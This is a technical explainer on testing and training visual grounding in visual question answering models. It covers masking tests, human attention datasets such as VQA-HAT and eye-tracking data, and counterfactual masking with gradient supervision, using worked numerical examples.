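# Masking the image regions people attend to in visual question answering: a test of models and a way to train them

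## Visual question answering, shortcuts and what masking can test

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, a model might be given a photograph of a street and asked "What colour is the hydrant?" VQA v2, for years the standard dataset, has 1.1 million questions about everyday photographs. People supplied 11.1 million answers, about ten per question, so the scoring can allow for cases where they disagree.

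A correct answer does not show how the model arrived at it. The hydrant fills a small part of the photograph, and a model can output "red" without using that part. *Visual grounding* is the degree to which a model's answer depends on the image regions that determine the correct answer. One way to test it is *masking*, which means removing or overwriting part of the image so that the model cannot use it, and then checking how the answer changes. How the masking is done depends on the form in which the model receives the image.

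### From photograph to model input

Most VQA research between about 2018 and 2022 used *region features*. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) introduced UpDn, the model that became the usual baseline. An object detector draws boxes around things in the photograph (the hydrant, a car, a stretch of kerb) and produces a vector of 2,048 numbers for each box. The detector can return up to 100 boxes, but keeping the top 36 worked almost as well, and 36 became the common setting.

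UpDn receives the box vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{36}$ rather than pixels, along with a vector $q$ that encodes the question. It computes a weight $\alpha_i$ from each $v_i$ and $q$, and forms the weighted average $\hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. It then combines $\hat{v}$ with $q$ and scores each of 3,129 candidate answers, which are the correct answers that occur more than eight times in the training data. An experimenter can mask a region in such a model by deleting its vector or setting it to zero. But the boxes overlap a good deal, so the vector of a larger box that contains the hydrant and the pavement may still encode the hydrant's colour. The experimenter therefore has to mask every box that overlaps the hydrant by more than some chosen amount.

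Current vision-language models (VLMs), usually a large language model with an image encoder attached, do not use boxes. The encoder divides the image into a grid of patches, and the language model receives a sequence of *visual tokens*, vectors that it processes together with those for the question's words. In Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), each 2×2 block of encoder features becomes one token, and the number of tokens varies with the image's resolution. Anthropic counts one token per 28×28-pixel block for its Claude models, so an 840×560 photograph becomes 30 × 20 = 600 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 reduces every image to 256 tokens, while its successor, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), has a maximum of between 70 and 1,120.

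With a VLM, an experimenter can overwrite pixels before the encoder or delete visual tokens after it. Deleting tokens is the weaker test, because the encoder may already have mixed information across patches, so deleting a token may not remove what was in its patch. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) give this caution in *Seeing without Looking*, where deleting 75% of the visual tokens at random lowered the accuracy of two VLMs by only about 3% on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present.

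Some efficiency methods rely on similar mixing inside the language model. In *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) remove visual tokens only after several layers, once the remaining tokens have had a chance to absorb their content. Their models keep 90–96% of full performance on questions about charts and about text in photographs after 80% of the visual tokens are removed. This doesn't show that 80% of a chart is irrelevant to the question, because the remaining tokens may carry information from the removed ones.

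### Two shortcuts

There are two quite different ways to be right about the hydrant for a bad reason.

A model can ignore the image and answer from the *language prior*, the answers that usually go with a question's wording. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes models that overwhelmingly replied "2" to "how many" questions and "white" to questions about colour. In the notation of *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020), the model should estimate $P(a \mid Q, I)$, the probability of an answer given the question and image, but falls back on $P(a \mid Q)$. This shortcut worked well on the data of the time. Agrawal and colleagues report 43.0% accuracy on VQA v2 for a network that received only the question, against 52.0% for a widely used model that also received the image.

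The model can also use the wrong part of the image. For example, it may answer "red" because a fire engine stands at the kerb. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, give the example of a system that reports people whenever a dining table is visible, because tables and people often appear together in training photographs. The fire engine and the table are *spurious regions*, which influence the answer but carry no evidence for it. A *relevant region* is one needed for the answer, according to annotators or records of where people looked while answering.

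Withholding the image tests whether a model relies on the language prior, but it can miss reliance on spurious regions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that six open-weight models answered 40–69% of its basic questions with the image and 5–9% without it. These models therefore depend heavily on the image for those questions, but the result doesn't show which parts of it they use.

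Separate evidence shows that irrelevant visual content affects answers. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave 13 models a picture belonging to a different question, and they were less accurate than with no picture at all. An unrelated picture is a cruder distraction than an irrelevant region of the right picture, but the result rules out the idea that models simply discard whatever is irrelevant to the question.

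### What VQA-CP v2 exposes

In an ordinary dataset, the training and test questions come from the same pool. If most hydrants in the training data are red, most in the test data are too, and a model that has memorised this pattern scores well. Accuracy on such a test is called *in-distribution* (ID) accuracy. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data whose statistics differ from those of the training data. Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP v2 ("changing priors") to measure it.

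They merged the training and validation parts of VQA v2 and grouped questions that begin with the same few words and have the same correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" share a group when both answers are "white", but the question about the dog goes in a different group if the answer is "black". They then put each whole group in either the training or the test split. If "white" is a frequent answer to "What color is the" in training, that pairing is deliberately absent from the test split. They assigned the groups with a greedy procedure intended to make the words needed at test time also occur in training, which succeeded for about 99% of the question words. The training split has about 438,000 questions and the test split about 220,000.

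Always giving the most popular training answer for the question type earns 32.1% on VQA v2 and 8.8% on VQA-CP v2, where it scores above zero only because annotators sometimes disagree. The question-only network drops from 43.0% to 16.0%. Models given the image also drop, the strongest of those tested from 59.7% to 36.3%. Shrestha and colleagues found that UpDn scored 84.0% on the VQA-CP v2 training questions and 40.1% on the test questions, while the same model trained on ordinary VQA v2 scored 64.4% on that dataset's validation questions. A drop of that size is good evidence that many answers came from the language prior, but a later rise in OOD accuracy is much harder to interpret because a method can produce one without improving grounding.

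The benchmark reveals little about whether models rely on spurious regions. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately left the distribution of images unchanged, so both splits contain the same kinds of scene, with the same objects appearing together. The test set does not separate red hydrants from fire engines. A model that infers a hydrant's colour from the fire engine is still right wherever the two appear together. When the model is wrong, the score does not show why, and finding out requires changing the image.

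### Removing the evidence and keeping only the evidence

The *removal test* masks the relevant regions and checks whether the answer, or its probability, changes. If the model was using the hydrant, masking it should make the answer less probable. The *keep test* masks everything except the relevant regions and checks whether the answer stays the same.

Each test has a standard score. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined both for text, where the "regions" are the words that support a prediction, and they carry over to images directly. Let $\hat{a}$ be the answer the model gives to the full image, whether or not it is correct. Then

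$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{a} \mid \text{full image}) - p(\hat{a} \mid \text{relevant regions only})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{a} \mid \text{full image}) - p(\hat{a} \mid \text{relevant regions removed})$$

The names can be slightly misleading. A well-grounded model has a *low* sufficiency score, because its confidence drops little when only the evidence remains, and a *high* comprehensiveness score, because its confidence drops a lot when the evidence is removed. A negative value for either score means that the model became more confident after masking.

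Suppose a model gives "red" a probability of 0.80 on the full photograph, 0.75 when only the hydrant is visible, and 0.20 when the hydrant is masked. Its sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 and its comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, both as one would hope. The table compares this model with two other invented models that give the same answer with the same confidence.

| What the model relies on | Full image | Hydrant only | Hydrant removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
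|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hydrant | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| The wording of the question | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The fire engine | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

The model that ignores the image has the best sufficiency score of the three, since masking cannot affect its answer. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, found this pattern in real models too. On many questions, the probability fell by less than one percentage point in the keep test and by less than 20 points in the removal test. Averaging the two scores separately over a dataset hides such cases, so they require that, on the same question, the answer stays the same when the model receives only the relevant objects and changes when it receives only the irrelevant ones. They check the answer rather than its probability because another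 answer can become more probable than the original while the original's probability hardly changes.

A poor comprehensiveness score does not always mean that the model used a shortcut, either. DeYoung and colleagues point out that people asked to mark supporting evidence often mark only enough to justify the answer. If an image shows two red hydrants and people marked only one, a model that still answers "red" after that one is masked may be correctly using the other.

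### Why a heat map is not enough

Masking is laborious, and models like UpDn seem to offer an easier alternative because their attention weights $\alpha_i$ can be displayed over the photograph as a heat map. High weights on the hydrant suggest but do not prove that the model looked at it.

An explanation is *plausible* if it matches what people consider relevant, and *faithful* if it reflects what the model used. An attention map that highlights the hydrant is plausible but may not be faithful, because the weight $\alpha_i$ only determines how much of a box's vector enters the average. The later layers also receive the question vector $q$ and can produce "red" from that alone. In models with many layers, each vector also already holds information from elsewhere in the input, so a high weight on the hydrant's position may not be a high weight on information about the hydrant.

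DeYoung and colleagues measured the gap for text models. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, attention agreed with human markings better than the three alternatives they tried. But removing the words that attention ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.036 on average, compared with 0.029 for words removed at random. Removing the words chosen by LIME, a method that perturbs the input repeatedly and records the effect on the output, lowered it by 0.213.

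UpDn, a milder case, has a single attention step over the boxes, and earlier tests that Reich and colleagues cite found its attention to be among the more faithful measures for that model. But when Reich and colleagues ranked the objects in the same questions by three measures of importance, the rankings differed greatly. Among questions that passed their combined test, attention ranked the relevant objects highest 60.9% of the time, a gradient-based heat map 10.4%, and leaving out one object at a time 29.8%. Someone who saw only one of these rankings would be confident, and possibly wrong, about which objects mattered to the model.

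### What the mask itself does

Masking is stronger evidence because it is an intervention. The question and the rest of the image stay fixed, so any change in the output must come from the masking. But blacking out a hydrant both removes the hydrant and adds a black patch, and either could change the output.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) showed how much the patch used to cover part of an image can affect a model's predictions. The researchers blacked out small squares in photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional image classifier. Its predictions shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", and they changed quickly even when the least important squares were covered first. With a quarter of the image covered, most predictions had little to do with what was left. Removing the regions that an explanation singled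 out changed predictions about as fast as removing random ones, so the removal test could not be used to distinguish a good explanation from a useless one on this model.

Retraining the classifier on images with random squares missing reduced the bias. It also helped to use a vision transformer, which takes an image as a set of patches, and drop the unwanted patches from its input instead of blacking them out. The transformer then mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related one. Dropping patches from the input also avoids the mixing that spoils token deletion after the encoder. With a closed model, however, outsiders can usually change only the pixels.

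VLMs misread masks too. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (Chaturvedi, Nair and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an advertisement in which a boy on a sofa in the jungle looks at a panda with a laptop. When the panda was blacked out, a model described a large black rectangle, identified it as a television, and answered that the boy was watching TV. Across 1,611 examples, masking the relevant region changed GPT-4o's answer 74.7% of the time, but masking a random region elsewhere, the *random control*, changed it 58.0% of the time. For Qwen2.5-VL the figures were 85.7% and 75.5%. These rates are high partly because the measure counts an answer as changed when its wording differs enough from the original. Only the difference between the two rates can be attributed to the region's relevance, so the first rate means very little without the random control.

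A mask can also hide too little. Lan and colleagues asked whether an object was present after blacking it out, either along its exact outline or with a rectangular box. Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the original POPE images, 90% with the outline mask and 74% with the box. They take the high rates as a sign that this current model can answer from the surrounding scene alone, which is the spurious-region shortcut. But a black shape with the exact outline of a hydrant still suggests a hydrant. The box removes that clue and also covers some of the surrounding scene, so either change could explain the gap between 90% and 74%.

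## How human attention maps are collected and turned into region scores

Masking the relevant regions of an image first requires a record of where they are. One such record, VQA-HAT (for "human attention"), covers almost 60,000 question-photograph pairs. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) built it in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* by having people sharpen parts of blurred photographs.

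### Sharpening a blurred photograph

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, each saw a blurred photograph with a question and dragged the mouse over the parts that would help to answer it. Repeated strokes over a part made it progressively sharper. For one photograph, workers sharpened the floor when asked "What type is the surface?" and the player and the racket when asked "Which game is being played?" The result is a human attention map, in which pixels the worker sharpened more have higher values.

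Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task. In one, workers saw only the question and the blurred image, and had to type the answer. They often stopped sharpening too early. Asked how many players are visible in a photograph of three, a worker might sharpen two, answer "2" and never find the third. A second version showed workers the correct answer, which largely fixed this, because someone who knows there are three players keeps looking. Its instructions also asked workers to sharpen as little as possible while leaving enough for another person to answer. The third version added the original sharp photograph. This gave workers the most information, but they had to imagine what someone who could not see that photograph would need.

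To compare the versions, a second group of people answered the questions from the partly sharpened images. They were right 75.2% of the time with maps from workers who saw only the question, 78.7% with maps from workers who also saw the answer, and 71.2% with maps from workers who saw the question, the answer and the original photograph. People shown the original photograph instead were right 80.0% of the time. Das and colleagues concluded that showing workers the answer but not the original photograph gave the best balance. The full dataset has maps for 58,475 of the 248,349 training questions in the first version of the VQA dataset, and for 1,374 of its 121,512 validation questions. About 800 workers took part.

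The small gap between 78.7% and 80.0% suggests that the maps rarely leave out something a person needs. But the second group could still see a blurred version of the rest of the photograph, so some of their correct answers may have come from the blurred areas, or from the wording of the question. The comparison doesn't include accuracy on a fully blurred image, which would help show how many. Blacking out everything outside the mapped regions gives a model less information than these people had.

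### How well models matched people

Das and colleagues then compared the human maps with the attention maps of two VQA models of the time, SAN and HieCoAtt. They reduced every map to a 14×14 grid, ranked the cells by attention and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. They also included a saliency model, which isn't given the question and predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds.

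| Map compared with a person's map | All validation questions | Only questions with off-centre human maps |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, attention from single words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, attention from phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, attention from the whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model, no question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person's map | 0.623 | not reported |

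The saliency model, which has no access to the question, agreed with people much better than the VQA models did, mostly because of *centre bias*. People wrote the VQA questions while looking at the photographs, so they tended to ask about prominent things in the middle. An artificial map with all its attention in the centre has a correlation of 0.458 with the human maps, which is also higher than that of every VQA model in the table, and 0.877 with the saliency maps.

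The right-hand column shows the results after the researchers dropped every human map that correlated positively with the artificial centre map. The saliency model's score fell below zero and the best VQA model came out ahead, which they found promising. However, the saliency model was almost certain to score poorly, because its maps closely resemble the centre map and the remaining questions are the ones where people's maps do not. The filter also lowers the scores of VQA models with any centre bias, so 0.114 may be slightly too low. Even so, on these remaining questions, the VQA models' attention had little to do with where people found the evidence.

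Das and colleagues also noticed that the more accurate model, HieCoAtt, agreed slightly better with people. That pattern did not hold across the five later models that Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) compared with eye-tracking data in *VQA-MHUG*. Correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.60. The most accurate model, a version of MCAN that takes a grid of image features, answered 70.2% of questions correctly but had the lowest correlation. The version of MCAN that takes region features had the highest correlation and answered 67.2% correctly. These correlations are not comparable with those from 2016, because the human maps come from a different procedure.

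### Enough for an answer, but not all the evidence

Das and colleagues warn that the regions marked in their maps may be sufficient to answer a question without being necessary. Any larger region that contains a sufficient one is also sufficient. For example, if a photograph shows a cat and the question is "What animal is present in the picture?", a map covering half the photograph is sufficient as long as the cat is in that half.

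They argue that finding the smallest sufficient region instead would be an ill-posed problem at the level of pixels. People would probably still recognise the cat if random pixels within it were blacked out, so there is no obvious point at which to stop removing them. They leave open which units, if not pixels, would make the idea of a necessary region meaningful.

The check with the second group tested only whether the sharpened regions were enough to answer the question. Nobody tried to answer with those regions removed, so the maps are better suited to the keep test than to the removal test. Like the annotators DeYoung and colleagues describe, workers who sharpen as little as possible will often leave valid evidence unmarked. A model trained to withhold its answer whenever the sharpened region is masked would learn to ignore that other evidence.

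Maps can also include parts of the photograph that are irrelevant to the answer, because workers sometimes sharpened large areas lightly while searching. Masking those areas removes the irrelevant parts too. Paying per task encouraged workers to sharpen less, since it rewarded finishing quickly.

### From a pixel map to a score for each box

For a model that takes boxes, such as UpDn, the map has to become a score per box. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, introduced the formula that later work on VQA-HAT adopted. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention at pixel $(i,j)$ of an image with $h \times w$ pixels, and let box $r$ contain $a$ of those pixels. Then

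$$E_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{a}\sum_{(i,j)\in r} A_{ij}, \qquad E_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{hw-a}\sum_{(i,j)\notin r} A_{ij}, \qquad s = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}}}$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ is the mean attention inside the box and $E_{\text{out}}$ the mean outside it. The score $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and is above 0.5 when the mean is higher inside the box than outside.

In an invented photograph of 100×100 pixels, the hydrant fills a square of 400 pixels. A worker sharpens the hydrant strongly, which gives each of its pixels a value of 0.8, and brushes lightly over everything else, which gives each of the other 9,600 pixels a value of 0.05. The detector returns three boxes. One surrounds the hydrant with a small margin, one contains the fire engine, and one covers nearly the whole street, including both.

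| Box | Pixels | $E_{\text{in}}$ | $E_{\text{out}}$ | $s$ | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | 500 | 0.650 | 0.050 | 0.93 | relevant | relevant |
| Whole street | 9,000 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.63 | relevant | not relevant |
| Fire engine | 2,000 | 0.050 | 0.088 | 0.36 | not relevant | not relevant |

For the hydrant box, the 400 hydrant pixels contribute 320 and the other 100 contribute 5, so $E_{\text{in}}$ is 325/500 = 0.65. Every pixel outside the box has the value 0.05, so $s$ is 0.65/0.70 = 0.93. If the score used totals instead of means, the street box would score higher than the hydrant box, because it covers 90% of the pixels and so contains 94% of all the attention in the photograph, compared with 41% for the hydrant box.

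Selvaraju and colleagues use the scores only to rank the boxes, but masking needs a threshold to decide which boxes to mask. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) sets its threshold by hand, at 0.55 for VQA-HAT. In this example, neither 0.55 nor 0.85 works for both masking tests. At 0.55, the removal test correctly masks the street box, whose vector may encode the hydrant's colour, but the keep test leaves that box visible, including the fire engine. At 0.85, the keep test correctly masks the street box, but the removal test leaves it visible, so the model may still have access to the hydrant's colour.

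Very large boxes can also score much higher than they do here, because the score of a box that covers almost the whole image depends on a thin strip of pixels outside it that is irrelevant to the question. If the worker had left the outer edge of the photograph untouched, $E_{\text{out}}$ for the street box would be 0 and its score would be 1, higher than the score of the box around the hydrant.

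### Eye tracking

VQA-HAT workers usually knew the answer before they started using the mouse. Their maps record where they thought the evidence for that answer was, which may not be where a person looks when working out the answer. Eye tracking records where people look, but the datasets cover far fewer questions. *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes AiR-D, the main eye-tracking dataset apart from VQA-MHUG. The other approach is to compute the relevant objects from the question, as in GQA (Hudson and Manning, 2019, *GQA*) and CLEVR-XAI (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*), both discussed later.

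| Dataset | Questions | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-HAT | 59,849 | What a worker sharpened in a blurred photograph |
| VQA-MHUG | 3,990 | Where three people's eyes rested, with no time limit |
| AiR-D | 1,422, plus 406 held back for testing | Where people's eyes rested during three seconds |
| GQA | about 22 million | Boxes of the objects that the question refers to |
| CLEVR-XAI | 139,761 | Exact outlines of the objects that the question refers to |

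For VQA-MHUG, Sood and colleagues tracked the eyes of 49 people as they read a question and then viewed the photograph. They turned each point where the eyes rested into a blurred spot and averaged the maps of the three people who saw each question. To check the maps, they used them to mask 300 photographs and showed these to two new participants, who answered correctly 62.4% of the time, compared with 63.9% for people who had seen the full photographs. Like the check in VQA-HAT, this is evidence that the regions marked by the maps are sufficient for answering the questions, though it comes from only two people.

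Sood and colleagues argue that mouse-based maps overestimate the relevant area, and their printed examples do show broader areas in those maps. On shared questions, VQA-HAT maps correlated at 0.61 with their gaze maps, compared with 0.77 between their own participants. On 195 AiR-D images, their gaze maps correlated at 0.71 with AiR-D's. But two VQA-HAT workers agreed with each other about as well (0.62) as VQA-HAT maps did with the gaze maps, so much of the gap could come from differences between individual workers rather than a consistent error in the method.

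People also look at things for reasons other than the question. Chen and colleagues compared gaze maps for different questions about the same image, using the 299 images in AiR-D that have two or more questions. The correlation was 0.71 overall, falling from 0.68 in the first second to 0.54 in the next and 0.44 in the last. People apparently take in the scene first, whatever the question, and only then turn to the objects they need. A mask made from all three seconds of gaze will therefore cover much that people would have looked at anyway. Masking the gaze map from a different question about the same image would be a stricter control than masking a random region.

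The gaze maps still contain information about the evidence. Chen and colleagues recorded each participant's answer, so they could compare the gaze of people who were right with that of people who were wrong. They measured how many standard deviations the attention inside the relevant objects was above the image's average. For the step of a question that asks for an attribute, such as a colour, the figure was 4.2 for people who answered correctly and 2.0 for those who did not. VQA-HAT does not allow this comparison because most of its workers did not have to answer the question.

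More recent gaze datasets are even smaller. *GazeVLM* (Wang, Qi and Chen, 2025) used a wearable eye tracker to collect gaze for 718 question–answer pairs.

### Labels computed from the question

Relevance labels for GQA require no new annotators because its photographs come with *scene graphs*, which list the objects in each image with their boxes, attributes and relations. Hudson and Manning's software generates questions from these graphs, and each question has a program that lists the steps to the answer. For "What color is the apple on the white table?" the program selects the tables, keeps the white one, finds the apple on it and reads off the colour. The objects the program selects along the way, here the table and the apple, are the relevant ones.

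These labels record what the question refers to and are free of centre bias and searching, but they inherit any errors in the scene graph. Luo, Sampat and colleagues checked 600 GQA questions by hand in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'* (2021). In 5.8% the question could refer to more than one object, in 4.3% the object was not clearly visible, and in 6.7% the recorded answer was wrong. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (2021) shows a photograph with a couch that the scene graph omits, and another where the graph has "windows" on a person's shirt. *Object-Centric Diagnosis of Visual Reasoning* (2020) describes questions for which several objects would be reasonable choices but the annotations accept only one. An omitted couch would spoil both masking tests, because the removal test would leave it visible and the keep test would hide it.

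Questions about absent objects are harder. If the answer to "Is there a red bottle on top of the table?" is "no", there is no red bottle to mark. Chen and colleagues, who use GQA's programs to define relevant objects, instead mark the objects in the scene that most often appear with the missing one. This is a sensible guess about where a person would look, but the evidence for "no" is the absence of a red bottle anywhere on the table.

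Since GQA's labels are already boxes, Ying and colleagues score a detected box by its *intersection over union* with the labelled one, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the labelled box exactly fits the hydrant in the invented example, the hydrant box scores 400/500 = 0.80 and the street box 400/9,000 = 0.04. This solves the problem of very large boxes in the keep test but makes matters worse in the removal test, because the street box now stays in place at any reasonable threshold.

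CLEVR-XAI avoids annotation errors by using computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey surface. Arras and colleagues render each scene a second time with the lights off and a unique colour for every object, which shows exactly which pixels belong to each object. Each of the 39,761 simple questions, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", has exactly one relevant object, so the mask is unambiguous.

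Arras and colleagues found no unique way to define which objects are relevant to the 100,000 complex questions, so they made several masks for each one. For the question "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", the narrowest mask contains only the objects that the question's program must identify individually, in this case the cube. A broader mask adds the objects to its left. The broadest mask that still depends on the question includes everything the program considered along the way, which could mean every grey object in the scene. If the keep test showed the model only the region in the narrowest mask, it would hide the objects the model has to count.

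The box score has the same weakness when the masks are exact. Ying and colleagues apply the same formula to CLEVR-XAI, with a value of 1 for pixels in the mask and 0 elsewhere. Any box that contains the whole mask then has $E_{\text{out}} = 0$ and a score of 1, whether it fits the object closely or covers most of the scene, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

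## Training on images with the attended regions masked

Researchers can use human attention maps to train models as well as test them. If a person needed to see the hydrant to answer "red", a model should stop answering "red" when the hydrant is masked. In 2020, Teney and colleagues tried to train VQA models to behave this way. They used the VQA-HAT maps to mask the attended regions in copies of the training examples, then trained the models on the originals and copies together. They added a second training objective, *gradient supervision*, which uses the difference between each original and its copy.

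Each masked copy is a *counterfactual example*, a training example changed slightly so that its correct output is different. For some text datasets, people write such examples by hand, for instance by editing a film review from positive to negative. Masking takes less work for photographs because it uses existing annotations.

### Making the masked copies

The recipe starts from the training split of VQA-CP v2. Teney and colleagues first set aside 8,000 randomly chosen questions as an in-distribution validation set. About 7% of the remaining 430,000 or so have a human attention map, which makes roughly 30,000 questions. For each of these, the procedure is:

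1. Look up the overlap score of each of the photograph's 36 boxes with the human attention map.
2. Mask every box whose score is above 0.2, and leave the question unchanged.
3. Set the label of every candidate answer to zero.

The model then trains on both the original and the masked copy.

The third step works because models like UpDn give each candidate answer its own score between 0 and 1. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at once. In one of the paper's examples, "What color is the frisbee?", the original image is labeled 1 for "orange". The masked copy is labeled 0 for "orange" and for each of the about 2,000 other candidates, which in effect means that the masked image supports none of the answers.

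Giving every answer a label of zero is reasonable for a question about colour, but less so for some others. If the mask removes the only hydrant, the correct answer to "Is there a hydrant?" is arguably "no" for the edited photograph, and the correct answer to "How many hydrants are there?" is arguably "0", yet the recipe gives both answers a label of zero. The fact that the hydrant is hidden rather than absent could justify training the model not to commit itself, but a model that receives only the remaining boxes has little to distinguish a hidden hydrant from a street without one.

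### What a threshold of 0.2 removes

The overlap score is the one that Selvaraju and colleagues defined for HINT, and Teney and colleagues used their precomputed values. It divides the mean attention inside a box by the sum of the means inside and outside it, so the condition for masking a box simplifies to

$$\frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}}+E_{\text{out}}} > 0.2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E_{\text{in}} > \tfrac{1}{4}E_{\text{out}}$$

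A box is therefore kept only if the mean attention per pixel inside it is at most a quarter of that outside. A box with the same mean attention as the rest of the photograph scores 0.5, so it is removed. By contrast, with the threshold of 0.55 that Ying and colleagues chose, a box is removed only if its mean attention is at least 1.2 times the mean outside.

Teney and colleagues do not report how many boxes their threshold removes or how much of the image those boxes cover. Both depend on how each worker used the mouse as well as on the threshold. In the invented street photograph from the previous section, the hydrant, street and fire engine boxes scored 0.93, 0.63 and 0.36. All three are above the 0.2 threshold, so the masked copy would contain nothing.

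The fire engine is masked in that example only because the worker brushed lightly over the whole photograph. If the worker had sharpened only the hydrant, the fire engine would score 0 and stay visible. An empty copy teaches the model not to answer from the question alone, which may weaken the language prior, but the model needs a copy that still shows the fire engine to learn that a fire engine is no evidence for the colour of a hydrant.

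A low threshold can be justified because the all-zero label is correct only if no usable evidence remains, and boxes overlap so much that a cautious mask has to be large. Teney and colleagues chose 0.2 by hand, after checking on a few training examples that it hid most of the relevant evidence. They say they avoided a threshold of 0 because it would also have masked the occasional box that covers nearly the whole image.

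Under the published formula, though, a cutoff of 0.2 would usually mask the very large boxes as well, because a box that covers nearly the whole image normally includes the place where the person looked. Its score could fall to 0.2 only if the thin strip outside it had at least four times as much attention per pixel as the box itself. Either the precomputed scores differ from those the published formula gives, or the masks also removed most of the very large boxes.

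### Gradient supervision

Simply adding the masked copies to the training data treats each original and its copy as unrelated examples. Teney and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because the difference between the two is what should change the answer. They propose gradient supervision to use that difference.

Let $x$ be the box features of the original image, $x'$ those of its masked copy, and $f(x)$ the model's score for the correct answer. The gradient $g = \nabla_x f(x)$ has one entry for each number in the input, which gives the rate at which the score rises as that number increases. As a whole, $g$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The loss compares this direction with a target direction $\hat{g}$, which lies along the line between the original and its copy:

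$$L_{\text{GS}} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot \hat{g}}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert \hat{g} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is therefore 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Training minimises $L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{GS}}$, where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the usual loss on the answers and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. Because $L_{\text{GS}}$ contains a gradient, each training step needs second derivatives, which take two extra backward passes through the model.

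The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the target $\hat{g}$. It defines $\hat{g}$ as $x' - x$, the vector from the original to the masked copy, but its justification uses the opposite vector, $x - x'$. The second version gives the intended result, because $g$ points in the direction that raises the score of "red", and that score should fall once the hydrant is gone. In *Counterfactual Gradient Alignment*, Erskine, Clifford and colleagues (2026) say clearly that moving from an example towards its counterfactual should lower the score of the true class. The rest of this explanation uses $\hat{g} = x - x'$.

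The argument for the loss is a first-order approximation. For a small change in the input,

$$f(x) - f(x') \approx g \cdot (x - x')$$

The left-hand side is how much the correct answer's score falls when the evidence is masked. For a gradient of a given length, the right-hand side is largest when $g$ points along $x - x'$. Aligning $g$ with $x - x'$ therefore makes the score depend as strongly as possible on what the mask removes.

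Suppose a small model has two inputs, $h$ for a red hydrant and $e$ for a fire engine, each 1 if the object is visible and 0 if not. The original photograph is $(1,1)$ and the copy with the hydrant masked is $(0,1)$, so $x - x' = (1,0)$. If the model's score for "red" is $3h + 4e$, its gradient is $(3,4)$, which has length 5. The cosine between the gradient and $x - x'$ is $3/5 = 0.6$, so the loss is 0.4. Masking the hydrant lowers the score by 3, but would lower it by 5 if the gradient had the same length and pointed along $(1,0)$. The table compares this model with three others. A positive score means the model answers "red".

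| Score for "red" | Gradient | Loss $L_{\text{GS}}$ | Both visible | Hydrant masked | Fire engine masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5e$ | (0, 5) | 1.00 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| $3h + 4e$ | (3, 4) | 0.40 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| $10h + 4e - 9$ | (10, 4) | 0.07 | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| $10h - 5$ | (10, 0) | 0.00 | 5 | −5 | 5 |

The third model gets both training examples right, answering "red" for the original and not for the masked copy, so training on the labels alone would change it little. But it still relies partly on the fire engine, since its score drops from 5 to 1 when the fire engine is removed. Gradient supervision can add to the labels here because it continues to penalise that reliance.

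If a masked box counts as a vector of zeros, the target $x - x'$ for real box features contains the original vectors of the masked boxes and zeros everywhere else. The loss pushes the model to ignore every unmasked box, including any valid evidence that the worker left unmarked. Inside the masked boxes, the loss favours a gradient proportional to the box's own vector. Probably only some of the 2,048 numbers that describe a hydrant concern its colour, yet the loss trains the score for "red" to respond to all of them.

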